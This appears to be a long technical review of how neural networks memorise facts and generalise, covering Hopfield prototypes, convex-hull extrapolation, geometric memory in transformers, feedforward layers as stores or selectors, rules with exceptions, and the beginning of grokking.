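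Prototypes are a limited form of generalisation, because they only remove noise. *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues, 2024) studied patterns that combine several hidden features. As more examples were stored, the network first became unable to hold the individual examples, and the features became attractors. With still more examples, the stored examples became stable again, and so did combinations of the same features that the network had never received, which are valid new patterns here even though mixtures are unwanted in ordinary storage.

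At that stage the network holds stored and new combinations equally well, which suggests that it no longer depends on having stored the particular example. Combinations of more features needed more examples. The result comes from simulations and calculations with random binary features, and it depends on the valid patterns being exactly the ones that mixing produces.

*Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models* (Cowsik and Sriram, September 2026) analysed patterns that form a tree, such as individual shoes under a general shoe, which is under clothing. The network stores only the patterns at the bottom. One calculation used seven levels, a 25% chance of flipping each unit at each level, and a cubic energy function. With six branches at each point of the tree, only the stored patterns were stable. With 15 branches, the prototypes at every level were stable too, and with 60,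 only the top prototype was stable. Too many similar examples can therefore blur the distinctions between prototypes, unless the energy function also becomes sharper.

They found a similar progression when they stored images from Fashion-MNIST and started the network at a picture of an ankle boot. With a sharp function, the network returned the same picture. As they made the function less sharp, the network returned a generic boot, then a generic shoe, and finally a blank image. The right generalisation depends on the question, since the generic shoe is a good answer when asking what kind of thing the picture shows but a poor one when asking which boot it is.

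Hopfield networks are recurrent, meaning they feed their output back in as the next input. A feedforward layer processes each vector once and has no attractors to settle into. A transformer has many such layers, but each has its own weights, so passing through them does not repeat one update. These results therefore show what similarity-based storage can do under repeated retrieval, but not that language models do it.

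Some useful retrieval is possible without attractors, though. Clark (2026), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, found that a recurrent network can briefly recall a pattern with high accuracy even when it holds too many patterns for any of them to be stable. A single step can also partly recover a prototype. If a memory holds five noisy copies of an archetype and receives a sixth, all five match it about equally well, so the output for each unit is roughly their majority vote. If each copy has 80% of its units right, the majority vote has about 94% right. A feedforward layer could compute this vote in one pass if its values were suitable for averaging.

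### Do deep networks only interpolate?

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, has long argued that deep networks generalise mainly by interpolation. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls them "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" and says they struggle to adapt to novelty. His argument assumes that real data lie on a manifold, a small, smooth part of the space of possible inputs. For example, photographs of a turning head have millions of pixel values, but a single number, the head's angle, accounts for most of the differences between them. According to a summary from the book's publisher, Manning, a network generalises well if its training data cover this manifold densely. Chollet thinks people can also generalise much further, by abstraction and reasoning.

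Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, dispute this with a precise definition. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, such as the triangle between three points on a page. They call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation if it lies outside. (They note that this has nothing to do with a model that fits its training data exactly.)

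In many dimensions, a new point almost always lies outside the convex hull of the training points. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, enclosing most new ones takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found similar results for real images, using the internal vectors that a trained network computed for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. When they kept only 10 of the vectors' 512 dimensions, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 dimensions only 1% did. Since such networks classify new images well, the researchers conclude that the networks must be extrapolating, and that being inside or outside the hull does not predict how well a model generalises.

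The geometry is correct, but it doesn't show whether a network blends stored items. The convex hull of the two keys in the earlier example is the line segment between them. A query of length 1 at 30° is not on that segment, so by this definition the memory extrapolates, even though its output is a blend of two stored values. If all inputs have the same length, no new input can lie inside the hull of the others. Many transformers rescale their vectors to about the same length just before the feedforward layer, so almost everything these layers do would count as extrapolation.

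Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, made a related objection and tested it on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets. The networks' last hidden layer had 128 neurons, but a second network could compress that layer's activity to between four and eight numbers with almost no loss of classification accuracy. In this smaller space, the vast majority of test images did lie inside the convex hull of the training images.

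Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they don't. For example, no corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but a flat drawing of a many-dimensional cube puts many corners in the middle. The warning has less force here because the networks could still classify images from the compressed version, so it must have kept most of what they use. However, neither result is about blending, since a point inside the hull can still be far from every training example.

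Bonnasse-Gahot therefore measured how close each test image was to the training images, and this predicted the network's accuracy better than the hull did. The effect was stronger in the better networks. These had learned to represent images in a way that made closeness more useful, but were no better at handling images far from the training data. This is what one would expect if the networks blend nearby examples, although unusual images may be harder for any method.

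*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that predictions for inputs very far from the training data tend towards a constant, which is often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. A similarity memory would behave in much the same way if none of its keys matched and the rest of the network supplied a default answer. The model that learned f(x) = 2x would not, because its output keeps growing with its input.

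## Do stored facts form a lookup table or a geometric arrangement?

In the constructions by Garcia and colleagues and by Dugan and colleagues, the embeddings are given in advance and the feedforward weights store the facts. But training a language model also adjusts its embeddings, so their arrangement could store some of the facts. A feedforward layer might then help the model recall a fact that the layer doesn't store.

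In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call a geometric arrangement of stored facts "geometric memory" and contrast it with a lookup table.

### Two formulas for the same facts

Suppose the facts are pairs of items that occur together, and Φ(u) is the embedding of item u, written as a column. A lookup table scores v as an answer to u by

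Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all stored pairs (a, b)

This is the outer-product memory again. The embeddings can be random because they only identify the items, and all the facts are in W, which stands for feedforward or attention weights. In its simplest form, a geometric memory has no such matrix, and the score is

Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v)

Training can then raise the score of a pair only by moving the two embeddings closer together or making them longer.

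Suppose Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan, Eve and Fay sit in a circle in that order, and a model learns only who sits next to whom. If the embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, the lookup table gives Ann a score of 1 with Bob and Fay and 0 with the other three. These scores don't show that Cat sits closer to Ann than Dan does. To find that out, the model would have to look up Ann's neighbours and then theirs.

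If the six embeddings now lie on a circle, 60° apart, Ann's score is 0.5 with Bob and Fay, −0.5 with Cat and Eve, and −1 with Dan. The scores decrease with distance around the table, although Ann never appeared with Cat, Dan or Eve in training. Each embedding has to fit both of its neighbours, which have to fit theirs, so the separate facts together shape the whole circle.

The circle has drawbacks as a memory. Ann's highest score is with herself, so the model needs another way to exclude that answer. Retrieval also becomes less precise as more people are added to the circle. With 60 people, a neighbour scores 0.995 and the next person along scores 0.978.

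### Finding a path the model has never seen

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph, in which thousands of separate paths lead out from one central node, to test what such a memory can do. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on every connection in one fixed graph, in both directions. They also trained the models on 75% of the paths to produce the full path from the centre when given the node at its far end, then tested them on the remaining paths.

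The first step is the hard part. A graph with 10,000 paths has 10,000 possible first steps, so guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. After that, each node has only one onward connection. To find the first step with a lookup table, the model would have to work backwards from the end node, one connection at a time, within a single prediction. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, the models predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, even when they had been trained to predict only that step.

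Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that gradient descent is unlikely to learn a chain of lookups from the final answer alone, because a chain with one wrong step does no better than a completely wrong one. When they froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data, while ordinary models improved within about 2,000. They call this result preliminary evidence, since a failure to learn does not prove that learning is impossible.

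The trained embeddings suggest how the ordinary models succeed. The first and last nodes of a path point in similar directions, even for paths that appeared only in the test. The model therefore needs only one comparison, to find which of the centre's neighbours is closest to the end node.

The model memorises the connections, because it could not infer any of them from the others. It generalises when it correctly predicts the first step of a path that was not in its training data. A memory for arbitrary facts can therefore answer questions that no training example answered, if the facts fit together into a larger structure.

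However, all the test paths had the same simple shape as the training paths, and the model failed on these large graphs when it saw each connection in only one direction. On a harder graph whose paths kept branching, accuracy was above chance but far less impressive when the test branches did not overlap with the training ones. Similar results for Mamba, which is not a transformer, suggest that geometric memory does not depend on the usual feedforward layers.

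### Why would training produce an arrangement?

The embeddings formed the same arrangement even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the model only on single connections, without path questions. After fine-tuning on the first steps of paths, such a model briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths.

The models also had enough capacity for a lookup table. Small networks with frozen embeddings and one trainable matrix memorised every connection in tiny graphs, such as a cycle of 15 nodes. With trainable embeddings, a geometric arrangement appeared even without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques for discouraging overfitting.

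Gradient descent also takes longer to find the geometry. It found a lookup table in about two steps when the embeddings were frozen, but took about 100 steps to find the geometry in one test and 200 in others. These runs used different learning rates, so the ratio is only rough. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the late appearance of the geometry to grokking.

For a graph with about as many connections as nodes, neither a lookup table nor a geometric arrangement is much more compact than the other. In a 15-node cycle, recording which node follows each node takes about 59 bits, or twice that if both directions are recorded, while giving every node two coordinates on a grid takes about 87. In a graph with many more connections than nodes, a geometry could be much more compact, as a rule is more compact than a list of its cases.

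To find out where the geometry comes from, the researchers trained a model that consists only of embeddings and uses the score Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v). It resembles Node2Vec, an older method for embedding graphs. The embeddings had 100 dimensions, but for the cycle the model ended up using only two and placed the nodes in a circle.

These two directions are eigenvectors of the graph. An eigenvector here gives each node a number, so that replacing every number with the average of its neighbours' numbers multiplies them all by the same factor. Around the table, the numbers 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 form an eigenvector with a factor of 0.5, and the alternating numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1 form one with a factor of −1. Smooth patterns, like the first, carry information about distance because they give nearby nodes similar numbers.

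Early in training, each step changes each embedding roughly in proportion to the average of its neighbours' embeddings minus its own. This is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the smooth pattern and −1 − 1 = −2 for the alternating one, so the alternating pattern shrinks four times as fast. As the embeddings become more alike, the smooth patterns almost stop shrinking, so they remain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this tendency a spectral bias.

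This explanation rests on experiments and a partial proof for models without middle layers, which cannot form an ordinary lookup table. It does not explain why a transformer, which could use either form, would favour the geometry. The transformers' arrangements were also less tidy, and the researchers suspect this is because these models partly use a lookup table. In one small network with larger initial embeddings and a low learning rate, they found only a lookup table.

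Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found no geometry in some of the same kinds of graph. They trained small transformers that memorised 60-node graphs almost perfectly, then compared distances in the graph with distances between the nodes' final-layer vectors. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the distances in the same order, was about 0.04 for chains and cycles but 0.63 for small-world graphs, in which most connections are local and a few are long-range.

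Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. If many nodes are interchangeable, many arrangements fit the training data equally well. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a clear circle for a cycle, whose nodes are all interchangeable, so symmetry alone can't prevent a geometric arrangement.

The choice of layer may explain more. A final-layer vector has to produce the next node, and neighbours in a cycle have no possible next nodes in common, so this task gives them no reason to have similar vectors. Neighbours in a small-world graph often share several possible next nodes, which could make their vectors similar even if the model doesn't represent the structure of the whole graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked at the input embeddings instead. Together, the two studies show that perfect memorisation does not guarantee a geometry in every layer, and that training conditions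 matter.

### A feedforward layer that selects

The path-star experiments don't show what the feedforward layer does when the embeddings hold the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a synthetic task with N subjects and R relations. Every relation pairs the subjects at random with the same set of N attributes.

A one-layer transformer can provably store all NR facts with embeddings of only 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions and a feedforward layer whose width is proportional to R log N. By contrast, in Nichani and colleagues' theory, which uses random embeddings, the number of attention or feedforward weights has to grow with the number of facts.

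The construction gives each attribute a code of 6 log₂N entries, each 1 or −1. The embedding of a subject contains the codes of all its attributes, one block per relation. The embedding of relation number j contains the number j, and attention adds the two embeddings together. For each entry z in block i, the feedforward layer computes

ReLU(z − p) − ReLU(−z − p), where p = 2|i − j|

In the block for the requested relation, p is 0 and the result is z. In every other block, p is at least 2, so both terms are zero and so is the result. The layer needs an extra stage of neurons to compute p, but none of its weights depend on any particular fact. The total number of parameters stays about the same, because the facts are now stored in the embedding table instead of the feedforward weights.

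Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers to see whether gradient descent finds a similar solution. Models with learned embeddings needed 128 dimensions to memorise all 65,536 facts about 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. With 8 relations and varying numbers of subjects, the dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects for learned embeddings. For frozen embeddings, it grew roughly with the square root, even though the feedforward layer widened along with the embeddings.

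A rough count supports the idea that the facts are stored outside the feedforward layer. The facts contain about 690,000 bits, and the feedforward layer of the 128-dimensional model has about 131,000 weights. Each weight would have to hold over 5 bits, well above the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The table of subject embeddings has about 524,000 numbers, each of which would have to hold only 1.3 bits.

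The researchers next fitted a linear map for each relation, from a subject's embedding to the vector of its attribute. The maps were nearly perfect on subjects left out of the fitting, but were at chance when the embeddings had been frozen. The researchers also used the maps to shift a subject's embedding just enough to change one attribute. The model's answer changed for that relation, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same.

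The strongest evidence comes from giving the model new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues randomly re-paired subjects with attributes and froze everything except the subject embeddings. They then calculated new subject embeddings from the linear maps, without further training. The frozen feedforward layer gave the new answers with substantial accuracy. A layer that had stored the old facts should have performed at about chance, as the models with frozen embeddings did. The layer in the ordinary models therefore selects the requested attribute from whatever the embedding contains.

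Garcia and colleagues' experiment with swapped feedforward layers gave almost the opposite result. But they had put the facts in that layer before training the rest of the model, while in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, training determined where the facts went. The experiments show that a feedforward layer can be a store or a selector, depending partly on which other weights can be trained.

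### Errors below capacity

If the embeddings are too small, the codes for different relations have to share dimensions, and the selector should sometimes return the wrong attribute of the right subject. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with smaller embeddings. The table compares learned and frozen embeddings at about the same accuracy. The last three columns give shares of the errors, and "similar" means one of the ten nearest embeddings.

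| Embeddings | Accuracy | Right subject, wrong relation | Right relation, similar subject | Attribute similar to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 24 dimensions | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Frozen, 128 dimensions | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Learned, 48 dimensions | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Frozen, 256 dimensions | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random wrong answer | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

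With 48 learned dimensions, the model gave the right attribute 36% of the probability on average and the same subject's other attributes 34%. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. The output therefore often blends several facts about one subject. If a real model behaved this way, it might answer a question about someone's birthplace with the city where that person worked.

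The frozen models made many of the same errors, probably because two questions about one subject always share part of their input. These errors therefore don't prove that storage is geometric, though they are much more common with learned embeddings. Both kinds of model rarely confused similar subjects, although one might expect such confusion from a memory that retrieves by similarity.

### Linear decoding in pretrained models

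In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for a related structure in a pretrained model, GPT-J. They studied how the model gets from the vector at the end of a subject's name to an answer. For each of 47 relations, they took eight examples and calculated how small changes in the subject's vector change the model's final vector. They averaged the results to get a linear map for each relation, which they then applied to other subjects.

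For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as GPT-J for most subjects. For "plays the instrument", for example, one map should lead from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar. But for company chief executives, no linear method matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although the model knew the answer for 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names to encode linearly in a single layer.

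They also inverted the maps to work out how to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer. For many relations, this worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with another subject's. So GPT-J's later layers use the attributes in the subject's vector, at least for these relations. But the maps did much worse on the original embeddings than on vectors from later layers, so most of the attributes must come from the layers in between.

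Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in five newer models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the output vector of an answer's first token from the subject's vector, then tested them on subjects not used in training. For facts about people, the right answer's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it always ranks first, was 0.44 at the embedding layer and 0.69 at the best layer. In three of the models, they also tested probes on facts the models could already recall, taken from T-REx, a dataset based on Wikipedia. The probes ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

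This evidence is only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and it can predict some attributes, such as a person's gender or main language, from the name alone. The probes also don't show whether a feedforward layer selects the answer.

### How far does this change the key-value reading?

In Ravfogel and colleagues' synthetic task, each subject is a single token, so one embedding can hold everything about it. Real names usually consist of several tokens that also appear in other names. The embedding of "Jordan" can't specify which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the same embedding is used for the country and for other people called Jordan. Some part of the model has to detect the combination of tokens and add the right attributes.

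Results from Ravfogel and colleagues support this. They trained a small language model on sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Linear probes on the embedding layer ranked the right answer first 71% of the time when each word was one token, and over 97% of the time in a similar experiment where each name was one token.

In larger pretrained models, early feedforward layers do much of the work of adding attributes to the subject's vector, as the experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia showed. The key-value reading therefore still fits these layers fairly well. The geometric account changes the next step, because once the subject's vector contains the attributes, the model only has to select one. Attention may do much of that selecting, since Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that one attention head per relation can replace the feedforward layer in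 their construction.

The evidence falls well short of showing that feedforward layers in real models are selectors rather than stores. The experiment with new facts used one-layer models and random facts. Hernandez and colleagues' edits show that GPT-J reads attributes from a subject's vector, but they don't show which weights put the attributes there. Still, these results weaken the assumption that if a feedforward layer helps to recall a fact, its weights must store that fact.

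## Can the same layer hold a rule and its exceptions?

A network that learns English past tenses has to apply a rule to new verbs and still return *went* for *go*. Statisticians long doubted that a model able to store arbitrary exceptions would learn the rule, because it could store all the regular verbs one by one instead.

Classical theory expresses this doubt with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. If the class fits them poorly, a model's error on new data must be close to its error on the training data. If the class can fit any labels, the theory gives no such guarantee. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

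### Networks that can fit anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a copy with random labels. A convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters fitted both versions perfectly. It classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. A simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, which is close to a single feedforward layer, fitted over 99% of the random labels and classified 50.5% of new images correctly when trained on the true ones.

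Each network had the same size and training method whether the labels were true or random, so the ability to memorise does not by itself stop a network from generalising. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the random labels.

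Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that much simpler models behave in the same way. A polynomial with powers up to 150 can fit pure noise, but if training penalises high powers more than low ones, it still fits simple data with a simple curve. On this account, generalisation depends on which solutions training is biased towards, not on how many the model could represent.

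### How an exact fit can be harmless

Belkin and colleagues found that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, typically below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. At the peak, there are almost no alternative solutions, and the fitted function has to bend sharply to pass through every training point. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training tends to find a solution with small weights, which is smoother.

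Their clearest case is a network with fixed random weights in its first layer. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 neurons it could not classify new digits at all, but its accuracy improved greatly as they added neurons. The pattern may matter less for language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally does not appear as researchers train larger language models, perhaps because regularisation and early stopping remove the peak in error.

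Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved that this requires the inputs to vary slightly in many directions that hardly matter for prediction, and that these directions must far outnumber the training examples. The model can then use those directions to fit the noise with little effect on its predictions.

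Suppose each input contains a useful part and a random "fingerprint", a vector of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. A correction along one example's fingerprint has its full effect on that example. On a new input it has about 3% of that effect, positive or negative, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the dimensions far outnumber the examples, the combined effect of all the corrections on a new input also stays small.

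### Why rare examples are worth storing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, goes further and argues that a model often has to memorise to reach the lowest error on new data. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised a label by

P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it)

The difference would be close to 1 for *went* and close to 0 for *walked*.

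Real data often have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. A large dataset therefore contains many examples that are the only ones of their kind. A learner cannot tell from a single example whether its kind is extremely rare or just common enough to come up again. If the learner ignores all such examples, it will be wrong about the kinds that do come up again.

Feldman calculates the error for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, even the best learner has an error of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

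The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If *dove* appears once as the past tense of *dive*, a learner should store it even though it might be a misprint, because most printed forms are right. The learner doesn't need to store a misprint of a verb that appears hundreds of times, since the other occurrences show the correct form.

The argument requires that storing one example also change the answers for others of its kind, as it does when a model retrieves by similarity. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Zhang, supports this for image classifiers. Memorised images significantly improved the networks' accuracy on test images that looked similar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

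### One model scored on both tasks

Feldman argues that memorisation is useful because it improves predictions on new data. But a language model also has to recall particular facts, such as the capital of France, whether or not they help with anything else. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) therefore score the same model on both a rule and its exceptions.

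In their synthetic task, each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of w⋆·x, where w⋆ is a hidden vector that defines the rule. With probability ε, the label is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, which stands for an arbitrary fact. The data doesn't mark which labels follow the rule and which are random.

The generalisation error is the share of new inputs for which the model breaks the rule. The memorisation error is the share of random labels in the training data that the model gets wrong. The learner cannot distinguish these random labels from label noise. The task differs from earlier work on noise only in that the model has to recall them.

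A linear model, which answers with the sign of w·x, cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. If w is at an angle θ to w⋆, the generalisation error is θ/180°. Suppose, in two dimensions, a fact lies 45° from w⋆ but has the label −1, where the rule gives +1. To fit it, w must be more than 90° from the fact and therefore more than 45° from w⋆, so the model gets over 25% of new inputs wrong. If w equals w⋆, the model follows the rule perfectly but gets about half of all facts wrong, because their labels are coin flips. With more dimensions, w has to turn less to fit a single fact, but there are also more facts to fit.

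### A kernel with two parts

Kernel regression can do better. It retrieves by similarity, like the memories discussed earlier, but training chooses a weight aᵢ for each stored example:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The answer is the sign of f(x). The kernel K depends only on the overlap ρ = x·xᵢ/d, which is about 1 for an input with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. Farné and colleagues show that, with many dimensions, all the kernels they study behave like

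K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

The two numbers μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the linear part and of everything else.

Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 training examples, each weighted +1 or −1 at random. Unrelated inputs again overlap by only about 0.03. Leaving out the factors μ₁² and μ⋆², the 2,000 linear terms add up to about 1.4 for a new input, while the squared terms add up to less than 0.1. Every example therefore influences every answer through the linear part. A sum of linear terms is itself linear, so this part learns a single direction, which is all the rule requires. The squared part has a large effect only when the input is a stored example, so it can store exceptions by correcting the answer for that example while leaving other answers almost unchanged.

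Farné and colleagues calculated the errors for ε = 0.1 and two rule-following examples per dimension. With so few examples, even the best possible learner gets a fraction 0.2008 of new inputs wrong. The table shows the error on the rule for three models, each with the regularisation that minimises this error. Square loss penalises the squared distance from the label, and hinge loss penalises only examples that are not on the correct side by a clear margin. The linear share is μ₁²/(μ₁² + μ⋆²), and erf is an S-shaped activation function.

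| Model | Linear share of kernel | Rule error, square loss | Rule error, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 0.2084 | 0.2094 |
| erf kernel | 91% | 0.2084 | 0.2068 |
| ReLU kernel | 73% | 0.2084 | 0.2031 |
| Best possible | – | 0.2008 | 0.2008 |

The models hardly differ on the rule but differ much more on the facts. With some settings, the ReLU kernel recalls the random labels almost perfectly and still follows the rule well. The erf kernel does not do both, presumably because its nonlinear part is too small. However, the figure of 0.2031 is for the setting that is best for the rule, where recall may be imperfect.

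### What regularisation trades away

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, with strength λ, to the training loss. As λ approaches zero, any kernel with a nonlinear part recalls every fact, however many examples there are. A larger λ penalises corrections for individual examples more heavily, so the model recalls fewer facts. Its error on the rule may fall at first, because the random labels distort its answers less.

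For square loss, the best λ for learning the rule is

μ₁²(π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. A kernel with a small μ⋆ can thus learn the rule just as well by using a larger λ, but it then recalls fewer facts. The ideal kernel needs no regularisation at all. It has a linear share of 2(1−ε)²/π, which is about 52% when a tenth of the labels are random and 16% when half are. This kernel recalls every fact and also has the lowest error on the rule that any of these kernels can reach with square loss. With hinge loss, no kernel achieves both exactly.

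These methods still use large datasets inefficiently. When some labels are random, multiplying the number of examples by 100 eventually cuts the rule error of a square-loss kernel by a factor of 10, while the best possible learner would cut it by a factor of 100. Farné and colleagues expect the same slower rate for hinge loss. It is not known whether any neural network can match the faster rate and also recall the facts.

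### A feedforward layer with fixed keys

The theory applies to feedforward layers through random-features networks, which are feedforward layers with a fixed random first matrix (the keys) and a trained second matrix (the values), where each value is a single number. The constructions by Nichani and colleagues and by Garcia and colleagues also start from random keys. As a random-features network gets wider, it approaches kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on the activation function.

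With ReLU, the same neurons serve both tasks, because

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The first term is linear and helps with the rule, while the second helps to store exceptions. No neuron has to specialise in one or the other. Farné and colleagues found that wider networks do better on the two tasks together, and that networks can recall the exceptions perfectly only if they are wide enough. So a single layer can hold a rule and its exceptions, at least when the rule is this simple.

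In a real transformer, training also adjusts the keys, and many layers work in sequence. Text also differs from random vectors, and the squared part stores exceptions cleanly only when unrelated inputs barely overlap. If two phrases have an overlap of 0.6, the squared part still gives 0.36, so a correction for one also affects the other, as with ROME's edits. The theory covers recall only for exact training inputs, not reworded ones. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since it shows that benign overfitting can differ greatly between normally distributed data and other data.

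### What learned features add

To test learned features, Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR-10. Cats have the label +1, dogs have −1, and automobiles have random labels that the model must memorise. The training set contains 6,144 images, 1,228 of them automobiles. The researchers trained convolutional networks, froze everything except the output layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation.

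With random features, the output layer that classified new cats and dogs best got a substantial share of the automobile labels wrong. Features from a trained two-layer network improved both scores but did not remove the trade-off. With features from a four-layer network, the output layer that classified new cats and dogs best also got every automobile label right.

Training can therefore produce features that make both the rule and the exceptions available at once. Farné and colleagues caution that depth may not be the cause, since the networks also differ in other ways. The task is also easier than the theoretical one in one respect, because all the exceptions are automobiles. A network that learns to tell cars from pets can treat the two groups separately, whereas the verb *go* does not look like an exception.

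### Wrong answers in small language models

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied exceptions in transformers with trained keys and several layers. They trained small models from scratch on two synthetic tasks, mainly with 5% of the answers wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which requires the model to identify the mentor first.

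The addition model learned the rule before the exceptions. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen their correct answers. It started to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

Even when the model gives a wrong answer it has memorised, it seems to have computed the correct one first. Du and colleagues converted the residual stream into token scores at each layer. For sums with wrong labels, the top-scoring digit at layer 2 was the correct one about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At layer 3, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

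The questions about people gave causal evidence. When the researchers removed the information about the mentor from the residual stream, the model became worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, even though it does not need to identify the mentor to recall such an answer to the question about Adam. The effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions.

They also estimated which connections between attention heads and feedforward layers each ability depends on. In many cases, the connections needed for new questions were a subset of those needed for the memorised wrong answers. This is less striking for addition, where recalling the wrong answers involved so many connections that some overlap was likely anyway. If pretrained models store exceptions in a similar way, removing memorised content from their weights may also damage general abilities.

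In the addition model, the last step depended on the feedforward neurons in the higher layers. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data contained the wrong equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, and the correct sum, 7,564, falls in the second range. After the model had memorised the wrong answer, the neuron's activation for this input fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its overall pattern stayed largely the same, with some added noise. Du and colleagues call this an "outlier heuristic". It resembles the theory's combination of a broad rule with narrow corrections, but it arises from training all the model's weights.

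When the researchers replaced the activations in these higher layers with those from before memorisation, the model mostly stopped giving the wrong answers but could still add. So the exceptions depended on small changes to neurons that also helped to compute ordinary sums. Du and colleagues saw the same progression from correct to memorised answers across the layers of a larger model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, trained from random weights. A pretrained model, which can already add before it is trained on a wrong sum, might store the exception differently.

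## When a rule exists, do models learn it or store the cases?

A network has to store arbitrary exceptions, but in arithmetic it could either store the answer to each sum or learn to add. Researchers can tell which it did by testing it on sums they left out of its training data.

### Fitting first, generalising later

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because counting starts again after 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations like this one, mostly with a "clock" of 97 numbers. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

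Power and colleagues trained a model on half of a division table. Its accuracy on that half was near-perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps and became near-perfect only after almost a million. They named this delayed jump grokking.

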